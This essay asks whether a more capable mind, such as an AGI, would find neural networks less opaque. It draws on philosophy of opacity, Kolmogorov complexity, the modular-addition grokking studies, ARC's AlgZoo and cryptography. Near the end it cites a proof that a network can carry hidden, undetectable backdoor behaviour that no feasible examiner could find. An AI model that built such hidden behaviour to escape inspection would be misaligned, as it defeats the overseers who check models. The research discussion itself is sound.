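# Does a more capable mind find neural networks easier to understand?

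## What it means for a network to be opaque to someone

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a person wrote. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output on a batch of examples with the output its makers want, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times. The engineers can read any weight in the finished network, but they usually can't say why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

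Some writers think neural networks are hard to understand because people read slowly, remember little and have no intuition for billions of numbers, so a more capable mind would find the same network clear. Others think part of the difficulty comes from the network itself, so any mind would face it. The answer affects what to expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that does intellectual work across fields at least as well as skilled people. An AGI could presumably read its own weights and improve them with some confidence if human limits are the only obstacle. Otherwise, it might find them about as hard to understand as its makers do.

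### From weights to behaviour

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, introduce networks with one small enough to write out. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network works in two steps:

h = Wx + c

y = w · max(0, h) + b

Here x is the pair of inputs, h is a pair of intermediate values (the "hidden units", or neurons), and the max operation replaces negative values with zero. Everything else is a weight in the broad sense, a number that training has to find. One choice that works sets all four entries of W to 1, c to (0, −1), w to (1, −2) and b to 0. That makes nine numbers, and few people who saw only the nine would recognise exclusive or in them. Running the network on every possible input helps:

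| Inputs | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle columns hold activations, the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes one input. Unit 1 counts how many inputs are on, and unit 2 comes on only when both are. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on. Interpretability researchers would call "how many" and "both" features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something. They would call the wiring that combines the two a circuit, which is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. The file doesn't contain these labels, so somebody has to run the network, guess what a unit stands for and check the guess.

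Real networks are much larger than this one. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, gives 4096 × 512 × 1024 as example dimensions for one block of weights. That is about 2.1 billion numbers, which would take a person 68 years to read at one per second without sleeping. Large networks also use the same neurons to represent several features, which researchers call superposition. A layer of a thousand neurons can represent far more than a thousand features if few of them occur in the same input, because each feature can have its own pattern across the whole layer and the patterns can overlap. A neuron may then respond to two or three unrelated topics, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present.

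Seeing every part of a system is not enough to explain it, a point that is older than modern AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg wrote that its owner would get a mountain of computer tape but would have no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A list of molecules doesn't supply those concepts, which describe how very many molecules behave together.

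### "Nothing is inscrutable"

On LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in the risks of AI, "giant inscrutable matrices" had become a stock phrase for what is wrong with modern networks. 1a3orn wrote a post against the phrase, part of which defends networks against supposedly clearer alternatives. Another short part makes a much broader claim that bears on more capable minds: "Nothing is inscrutable. Everything can be understood." 1a3orn's reason is that confusion is a feature of the mind that has it, not of the thing it is trying to understand.

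This draws on what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake a property of their own thinking for a property of the world. LessWrong's entry on the fallacy (2025) illustrates it with a tossed, covered coin. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the 50% that an onlooker assigns to heads can't be a property of the coin. Wikipedia's article *Mind projection fallacy* also describes a "negative" form, in which a person doesn't understand something and concludes that nobody can. Someone who looks at a file of weights, gives up and declares it inscrutable in itself makes this error.

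The error is real, but correcting it doesn't require going as far as 1a3orn's conclusion. A property can depend on both the perceiver and the thing perceived. Sweetness, Wikipedia's other example, comes from human perception and so isn't an inherent property of sugar molecules. But the same tongue finds sugar sweet and salt not sweet because their molecules differ.

1a3orn's own illustration is historical. An astronomer in 1600 looks at the vast tables of observations from Tycho Brahe's observatory, complains about the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars and recommends some wholly different approach. He would have been pointing away from the very tables that let Johannes Kepler discover his laws. One reply under the post took the analogy apart. The motions in Brahe's tables follow simple laws, while intelligence probably has no equally simple program behind it. Besides, Brahe's numbers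 were measurements of something else, and more of them helped; the weights of a network are the thing itself. The reply seems right about what the story can prove. A huge table may hide a short rule, and a person who despairs too early will miss it. Whether a given table does hide one depends on what produced the table, and Kepler's talent had no influence on that. (1a3orn's separate claim, that the subject matter a network trains on makes it hard to read, also gives the network's content a share in the difficulty.)

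Another commenter objected that the post made interpretability sound too easy, and gave superposition as one reason it is hard. 1a3orn agreed that the post said too little about the concrete difficulties.

### Opaque to whom

Philosophers of science had debated the same question for years, mostly using computer simulations as their example. The others start from Humphreys's definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Ordinary opacity can end when X learns more, but essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same. Humphreys thought simulations were essentially opaque to people because no human or group of humans can in practice follow so many steps so quickly.

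The definition applies easily to language models. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither users nor engineers can at present survey the steps behind a model's output in real time. He adds that an instance of a model such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also seems unable to see its own internal workings, which would mean that being the network does not help a model understand it.

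Both definitions refer to X, so we can ask how opacity changes as X becomes more capable. San Pedro (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity should come in degrees and that the degree depends on the agent, the time and the process. An agent may find a process less opaque after studying it for a year. Two agents with different abilities may find the same process opaque to different degrees, and one agent may find two processes opaque to different degrees at the same time. An agent's nature limits how far the opacity of a given process can fall for that agent, though it may be able to fall further for another agent.

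Boge and Grünke define fundamental opacity as opacity to every agent, of whatever nature, at every time. Their test is whether something would be opaque even to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect for which nothing in the past or future is uncertain. A particle's exact velocity in Bohmian versions of quantum theory may meet this standard, because no conceivable experiment can determine it. By this test, neural networks are only contingently opaque. Each step follows from the one before by a rule that anyone with the code can review, so the demon could work through every step. This seems to support 1a3orn's position.

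There are two objections to explaining opacity by the limits of the agent trying to understand a system. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity, including some in machine learning, doesn't arise from the agent's limits, doesn't respond to them and so can't be explained by them. The second of these claims can be tested by raising the agent's abilities and seeing whether the opacity shrinks. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From apophatic interpretability to accountable explainability*, likewise call opacity a structural feature of complex models that can persist in fully specified, deterministic systems. But they describe it as resisting stable *human* understanding, which leaves open whether a non-human reader could understand such systems. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers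 who neglected good software engineering and produced programs that are hard to maintain, rather than to human nature or complexity as such. On that view, the same people, with no change in their abilities, would understand a better-built program.

Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) argues that Humphreys' definition is too narrow. It imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and the values of all the variables one step earlier. She may still not grasp that those earlier values are the reason, and she may be unable to say what would have happened had one of them been different. By Humphreys' definition nothing remains opaque to her, yet she lacks what most people would call understanding, which also weakens the argument from the demon. The reverse problem occurs in Conway's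 Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule about their neighbours. The rule is easy to learn, but people still find it very hard to understand how its outcomes arise.

Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty in knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. For example, a climate simulation might yield a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. Nobody can follow the electronics or the arithmetic behind that figure, but scientists can explain it at a third level, using the model's initial state and equations, because they wrote the equations. A trained network usually comes without this third level, because its makers wrote the training procedure and that procedure set the network's weights. Interpretability research tries to supply the third level after training.

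Beisbart's wording ties opacity to humans, which suits his purpose but would settle the question about other minds by definition. A slightly looser definition leaves that question open. Here, the understander is whoever or whatever tries to understand a system, whether a person, a research group or an AI, and the target is that system. A target is opaque to an understander who cannot, with the resources at hand, answer a given kind of question about how the target works.

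### Relative to a mind, or only in it

Everyone in this debate except perhaps Alvarado can accept that how hard something is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it. It doesn't follow that the difficulty lies only in the understander, as the example of a shelf shows.

Suppose a shelf hangs 2.1 metres above the floor, and one person can reach 1.9 metres and another 2.2. The shelf is too high only for the first person, though its height is the same no matter who is trying to reach it. Whether it is too high depends on both its height and the person's reach, so the first person can get a jar down by lowering the shelf or by asking a taller friend.

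Let D(u, t) be the difficulty that understander u has with target t, for some fixed kind of question. Difficulty is relative to the understander if D changes with u while t stays the same. It is only in the understander if, for a given u, D is the same for every target. Stated this strictly, the second claim is false, because a patient reader can master the nine-number network in ten minutes but makes no progress with two billion weights.

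A defender of 1a3orn will say the claim was milder, that for every target some possible understander would find it easy. This may be true of networks, and Boge and Grünke's demon is an argument for it. But it doesn't follow from relativity either, just as the existence of taller people doesn't put every shelf within somebody's reach. We can also infer little from a demon with unlimited speed and memory about an AI that is twice as clever as a good researcher, or even a hundred times. If the shelf is ten metres up, another ten centimetres of reach makes no practical difference. Anyone who expects a particular more capable mind to read networks with ease needs to know how steeply D falls as capacity rises, and we can't work that out from an argument about where confusion resides.

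### Four things that people call understanding

D also depends on the kind of question. "Understanding" can mean at least four different achievements, and someone may have one without the next.

*Predicting* means saying what the target will do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this trivially by running the network. It is harder to predict without running it, or to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Beisbart draws here on a list of abilities by the philosopher Alison Hills. The demanding ones are inferring how the outcome would change if the conditions changed, and inferring from a changed outcome what must have been different. Laplace's demon could do both by brute force, running the network again for every possible change. It is debatable whether that counts as understanding or as a very fast substitute for it.

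*Giving a short true explanation* means saying how the target works in far fewer words than it would take to list its parts, without saying anything false. For the small network, "Count the ones, and take away two if both are on" is such an explanation. The demon may not need one, but people and any other minds with finite memory do.

*Controlling* means changing the behaviour in a chosen way. 1a3orn ranks control near the top of what interpretability can achieve, because "understanding should enable control", and cites two examples: an edit that made a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as a building in Rome, and a maze-solving network that researchers redirected by altering a single activation. One of the maze researchers replied that the second description overstated the result, because in many mazes the method could send the agent to only perhaps half of the locations. Control also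 does not require understanding, since engineers routinely change a network's behaviour through ordinary training without knowing which circuits they are changing.

*Guaranteeing* means showing that the target will never do a certain thing, whatever the input. For exclusive or, testing all four possible inputs is enough. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^470 possible prompts of a hundred pieces, which is far too many to test. Even when a rule is perfectly clear, it can be hard to prove what it will never do. The Collatz conjecture, for example, says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. A schoolchild can explain this rule and work out any given case, but mathematicians have failed for decades to prove the conjecture.

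People often confuse these four when they make claims about what a more capable mind would see in a network. For example, a mind that could predict a network's next answer at a glance might still be unable to guarantee anything about the answer after that.

### How short a description can be

Some of what makes a target hard can be measured without mentioning any mind. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For an object written as a string x and a fixed programming language U,

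K(x) = the smallest length of a program p such that U(p) = x.

A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the whole record. Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

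If a machine must be able to rebuild a network from an exact description, no mind, however capable, can make that description shorter than K. A rougher account can be shorter because it leaves things out. A conditional version of the measure, K(x | y), accounts for what someone already knows. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Someone who already knows the right y may need only a few more lines.

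The measure has two limits. First, K measures the length of the shortest description, not how easy that description is to understand. Someone who has the training code, the data and the random starting values can regenerate all the weights exactly if training is deterministic, so K can't be much greater than the length of that recipe. But having the recipe doesn't explain any of the network's answers. Second, no algorithm can calculate K for every object, so someone who has failed to find a short description can't in general tell whether one exists. Greater capacity can't lower K, but it may help someone find a short program that a less capable searcher missed.

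### Changing one thing at a time

We can find out where a difficulty comes from by changing one of four factors, keeping the other three and the kind of question the same, and seeing whether the difficulty changes. The factors are the target and the understander's capacity, access and prior knowledge. Capacity is general problem-solving power (intelligence, memory, speed and computing power). Access is what the understander can read, run, alter or share of the target, such as its weights, its activations or a secret key. Prior knowledge is the y in K(x | y).

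If a network becomes easier to understand as the understander's capacity rises, the part of the difficulty that went away was relative to the understander. If the same understander with the same access understands one target well and another badly, the difference comes from the targets. Both can be true of the same network. If a large increase in capacity doesn't help but one more form of access removes the difficulty, the understander lacked access rather than intelligence.

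Comparisons that separate the effect of capacity from that of prior knowledge are rare. Researchers can use one AI model, called the explainer model, to describe the inner workings of another, and they can replace the explainer with a stronger model while keeping the target the same. But the stronger model has usually also been trained on more text, including more papers about neural networks, so better explanations could come from greater capacity, more prior knowledge, or both.

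## A small addition network that people decoded

In at least one case, people who could not at first understand a network later explained it with school trigonometry, without needing to become more intelligent. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so. Adding modulo 113 means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work the same way with 12, which is why five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

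The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the two inputs. An attention step then brings information about both inputs to the position where the network gives its answer, and 512 neurons process the result. The network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score. A network with these dimensions has roughly 225,000 weights.

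There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and training used 30% of them. The network soon memorised these, getting all of them right but doing badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds them by rotating around it. A number n becomes the angle 2πkn/113, where 2π is a full turn and k, the frequency, is how many times you go around the circle while counting from 0 to 113. The network uses five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The computation at each frequency has three steps, in which w stands for 2πk/113.

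1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn back by c: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

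The network then adds up the five cosines for each candidate:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

(The real network also multiplies each cosine by a constant. This doesn't change the winner as long as the constants are positive.)

In the earlier example of 100 + 20, the candidate 7 makes a + b − c equal to 113, which cancels the 113 in the denominator and leaves an angle of 2πk. That is a whole number of turns, so every cosine has its maximum value of 1. For the candidate 8, a + b − c is 112, and no angle is a whole number of turns.

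| Frequency k | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Score | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The last column shows why using only one frequency would be a poor choice. At frequency 14, moving eight numbers along brings you almost back to the start (8 × 14 = 112), so 15 looks nearly as good as 7. Frequency 35 puts 15 almost opposite 7 on the circle, which lowers 15's score.

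### Checking the account by removing parts

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. The team then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. The embedding had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well.

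A pattern visible in a network may play no part in its answers, so the researchers also replaced or removed components and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except those five frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

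They ran a similar test on the neurons. If the account is right, the output weights should use only ten patterns from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the loss. Removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal odds. The network often did better without the parts the account leaves out, which is good evidence that those parts were mostly noise and not a second mechanism.

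Knowing the mechanism also let the team measure progress that accuracy didn't show. They took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each would do with the five frequencies alone. The circuit had been growing since about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on unseen sums improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. But Nanda and colleagues had to decode the finished network first, and they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

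### What made the network readable

The people who decoded the network could read every weight and activation and run every possible input from the start. Their mental capacity was the same before and after they understood it. They relied on prior knowledge, above all of Fourier analysis, which mathematicians developed two centuries ago for different purposes. An equally clever team without it would have had to invent it or spend a long time puzzling over wavy plots. The actual team also knew exactly which task the network performed, and they put in what they describe as a significant amount of manual effort.

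This supports part of 1a3orn's claim, since the network looked like noise until people examined it in the right way. But their success also depended on what the network had learned. Before pass 1,400 of training, it answered from memory and didn't use the five frequencies, so the same people, with the same knowledge and access, would have found no addition on a circle. A memory of some 3,800 sums probably has no explanation much shorter than a list of them.

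Weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training, moved the network from the memorised list to the circular method. The circular method needs smaller weights, so weight decay favoured it and later removed what was left of the memorised list. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. The decoders therefore succeeded partly because a training choice had produced a tidy network for them to study.

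### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same addition task can learn different algorithms, so decoding one doesn't necessarily explain the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add modulo 59. A standard transformer seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and Liu's team call the Clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does. When they fixed the attention step so that it treated both inputs equally, training produced a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

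Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle. The Pizza then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite "slices" containing the midpoint. This takes an absolute value, which neurons can easily build from the max operation, whereas the Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs. However, the factor in front is zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the midpoint falls at the centre whatever their sum is. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

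That weakness helped the researchers identify the algorithm. In the altered network, the correct answer's score depended on the difference between a and b, as it would under the Pizza algorithm but not the Clock. When the researchers kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. Other networks learned more complicated solutions that didn't use circles.

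Two papers from 2025 dispute how deep these differences go. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all the known solutions are versions of one method. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. In the table above, frequency 14 hardly separates 7 from 15, but frequency 35 does.

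Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same flat disc of midpoints in both, at the stage where the two should have differed. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The papers share five authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. If their conclusion is right, the circles and the final sum of cosines are still roughly as Nanda and colleagues described them, but the usual explanation of how the attention step gets from one to the other is wrong. The removal tests could not have caught this, because they checked which frequencies the network used and not how it combined them. The researchers could predict the effect of removing parts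 of the network and may still have misunderstood one of its steps.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Disputes like this are a reason to want a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of having understood. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on proofs about a network's accuracy. Each proof is a calculation that uses the network's weights to find a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how it works, but that proof is very long. A lower bound of 0% needs no calculation, but it is useless. Knowing how the network works should make it possible to find a short proof that gives an informative bound.

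They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
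| Use the network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because the structure of these networks guarantees the rest. The third is even shorter but gives a much weaker guarantee, because the explanation it relies on is only approximately true. It treats the attention weights as one clean pattern plus small leftovers, and a proof has to assume that the leftovers do as much damage as possible. In some attempts, these worst cases added up from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee was trivial, although the real errors were tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise does not build up.

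A proof takes the same number of operations to check whoever checks it, so its length doesn't depend on the checker's ability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging accounts of networks, adds that the method can grade any explanation of a mechanism, wherever it came from. If the suspicion about noise is correct, a more capable mind would get stuck at the same point. But this is only a suspicion, and as with Kolmogorov complexity, a better mathematician might still find a shorter proof.

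The measure is also stricter than most people's idea of understanding, because it tests whether an explanation is good enough to support a guarantee. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes these networks clearly and almost correctly, but the proof built on it guarantees only 70%. An engineer who wants to repair a fault may not need such a guarantee.

### A task that needs no learned numbers

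One objection to drawing lessons from modular addition is that a programmer can write it in one line, as the remainder of a + b after division by 113, with no learned numbers. This short, exact description of what the network should do existed before anyone trained it, and the people who decoded the network knew it. Nobody has such a short description for English. A program that continues English text well has to contain the past tense of "go", the capital of Mongolia and a huge number of other facts that don't follow from any rule, so any complete account of the program will be long, no matter who reads it.

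So the addition network can't show that language models have short complete explanations, and they very probably don't. The objection is weaker against narrower questions. Someone can ask how a language model adds two numbers without asking for everything it knows about Mongolia, and part of the answer may be as compact as the circle. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and they thought the analysis would have to be automated (researchers have since begun to give such work to AI agents). Three years later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), led by the interpretability company Goodfire, still reported little progress in explaining how the weights of language models carry out their computations. As a starting point for further analysis, it offers a way to split those weights into small components, few of which matter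 for any one input.

The objection also suggests that a network should be easy to decode when its task is simple, and that turns out to be wrong.

### Unexplained networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform tasks that a beginner could program, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it seriously tried to understand fully has 432, and that attempt failed.

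This seems odd, because Nanda and colleagues say they "fully reverse engineer" an addition network with hundreds of times as many weights. Much of the difference comes from what each group counts as a full explanation. ARC wants an explanation that can be used to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying out examples. It then counts in bits how much remains surprising, including every convenient fact that the explainer had to look up. The explanation is full if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training put into the weights.

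The smallest network that ARC describes in detail meets the standard. It has ten weights and identifies the smaller of two numbers. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of six regions, and checking these regions one by one gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of which come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. Training probably had to tune those coefficients that finely, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

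The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers one at a time, updates its 16 neurons after each, and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could explain some of the neurons. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raised the maximum. Five neurons have few enough strong connections to be explained this way, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected. ARC also used these ideas to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99%, but it still can't explain how most of the trained network's neurons work. Readers who took up the challenge have described more of them, but those descriptions don't yet give an estimate of the network's accuracy.

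More computing power alone would not fix this. The number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a list of them all would soon contain far more bits than the weights do. A much faster mind could work through the list and learn the network's accuracy, but it would still lack an explanation by ARC's standard. A more inventive mind might find a regularity among the eleven neurons that people have missed, much as Fourier analysis revealed the circles, but nobody knows whether there is one. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random examples. It is now looking for algorithms that produce such estimates automatically, an approach it calls ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

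## Encryption: a difficulty that extra capacity does not remove

People explained the addition network because they already knew Fourier analysis, and a more inventive mind may yet explain ARC's network of 432 weights. By contrast, greater speed or intelligence makes almost no difference to reading an encrypted message without the key. Under the standard assumptions of cryptography, nobody can do it, even though anyone with the key can read the message at once.

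Suppose the key is a random string of 256 bits, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. A searcher who tries a billion keys per second would need about 2 × 10^60 years on average to find the right one, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Making the searcher a billion times faster is like shortening the key by 30 bits, because a billion is about 2^30, and searching the remaining 226 bits would still take about 2 × 10^51 years. To finish within a year, the searcher would need almost seven successive billionfold improvements. A large quantum computer could search N keys in roughly √N steps, but that still leaves 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion per second.

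So D(u, t) hardly changes as the understander's capacity rises, but 32 bytes of extra access reduce it to almost nothing. The difficulty is relative to the understander, as 1a3orn's view predicts, but it depends mainly on what information the understander has.

This assumes that no method is much better than trying keys. Codebreakers have often succeeded by finding a flaw in a cipher, which takes intelligence more than speed, and nobody has proved that today's ciphers have no such flaw. An old cipher called the one-time pad doesn't depend on that assumption. Its key is random, the same length as the message and never reused. One key would turn the encrypted text into "attack at dawn" and another into "retreat at six". Both keys are equally likely, so even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't tell from the encrypted text which message the sender wrote.

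### Information that an observer can use

Classical information theory ignores how much work it takes to extract information. By its standards, a long message encrypted with a 256-bit key tells an eavesdropper nearly everything about the sender's plans, because unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that produces sensible text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. Each method f looks at the evidence x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is

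H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve

and the usable information that X contains about Y is the uncertainty that X removes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a long message orders either an attack or a retreat, with equal odds, and the sender picks a new key every time. With no evidence (written ∅), the best anyone can do is give each answer a 50% probability, which leaves one bit of uncertainty.

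| Observer | Uncertainty without evidence | Uncertainty with evidence | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, encrypted text only | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Any feasible observer, encrypted text only | 1 bit | about 1 bit | about 0 |
| Any feasible observer, encrypted text and key | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Decrypting a message adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative". The measure also covers much milder difficulties. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information in a form that a linear method, which can only take weighted sums, cannot use. A slightly larger V would solve that problem, but no feasible V is large enough for the encrypted message.

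Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V limits how long a method may run but not how long it takes to find the method. If the sender used the same key for every message, a program with that key written into it would run quickly. A V that contains all fast methods would include this program, so the formula would count the messages as usable even though the eavesdropper has no way of finding the program.

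### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Consider all the programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible data X. Let P* be the one with the smallest total of

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data once you have the program. Epiplexity is the first term for the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The second term, H_T(X), measures what still looks like noise to this observer.

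Encryption shows that a string can have a short description that no observer can feasibly find without the key. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string, say from 256 bits to a million. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is small, because the generator's code and the key can reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, an observer without the key finds almost no structure in such strings and nearly the maximum amount of noise. The proof covers any observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length.

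They also compared targets with equally short descriptions. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is on or off and updates according to its own state and its two neighbours' states. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The team ran three such rules for 48 steps on 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from noise. On rule 54, they extracted a lot of structure and kept improving with more computing power. The models were of the same kind and every rule was eight bits long, so the difference came from the targets.

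Rule 30 is not a cipher, though, and a laptop can run all 48 steps almost instantly. The models lacked an efficient way to carry out the steps. In a second experiment, which was closer to a key search, the team hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The computing power needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination.

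### A network can be a cipher

Neurons can imitate the logic gates of a computer chip, so a large enough network can perform any computation that a chip can. The nine-number network computes exclusive or, a basic operation in ciphers. An engineer could therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it takes a 256-bit key and outputs a fixed sentence encrypted with that key.

If a network implements a cipher, its maker could explain every layer, and anyone could predict the network's output for a given key by running it. But finding the key that produced a given output requires breaking the cipher, even for an AGI that can see every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a network can contain hidden behaviour that no examiner with a feasible amount of computing power could detect.

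So if those assumptions hold, there are questions about some networks that no mind that could actually exist would be able to answer.

### Questions that are hard for every algorithm

Some questions about a network can be hard to answer even if nobody has put a cipher in it. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of answering a question grows with the size of the input, even for the best possible algorithm. Its results would also apply to an AGI on ordinary computers, because the AGI would be running an algorithm.

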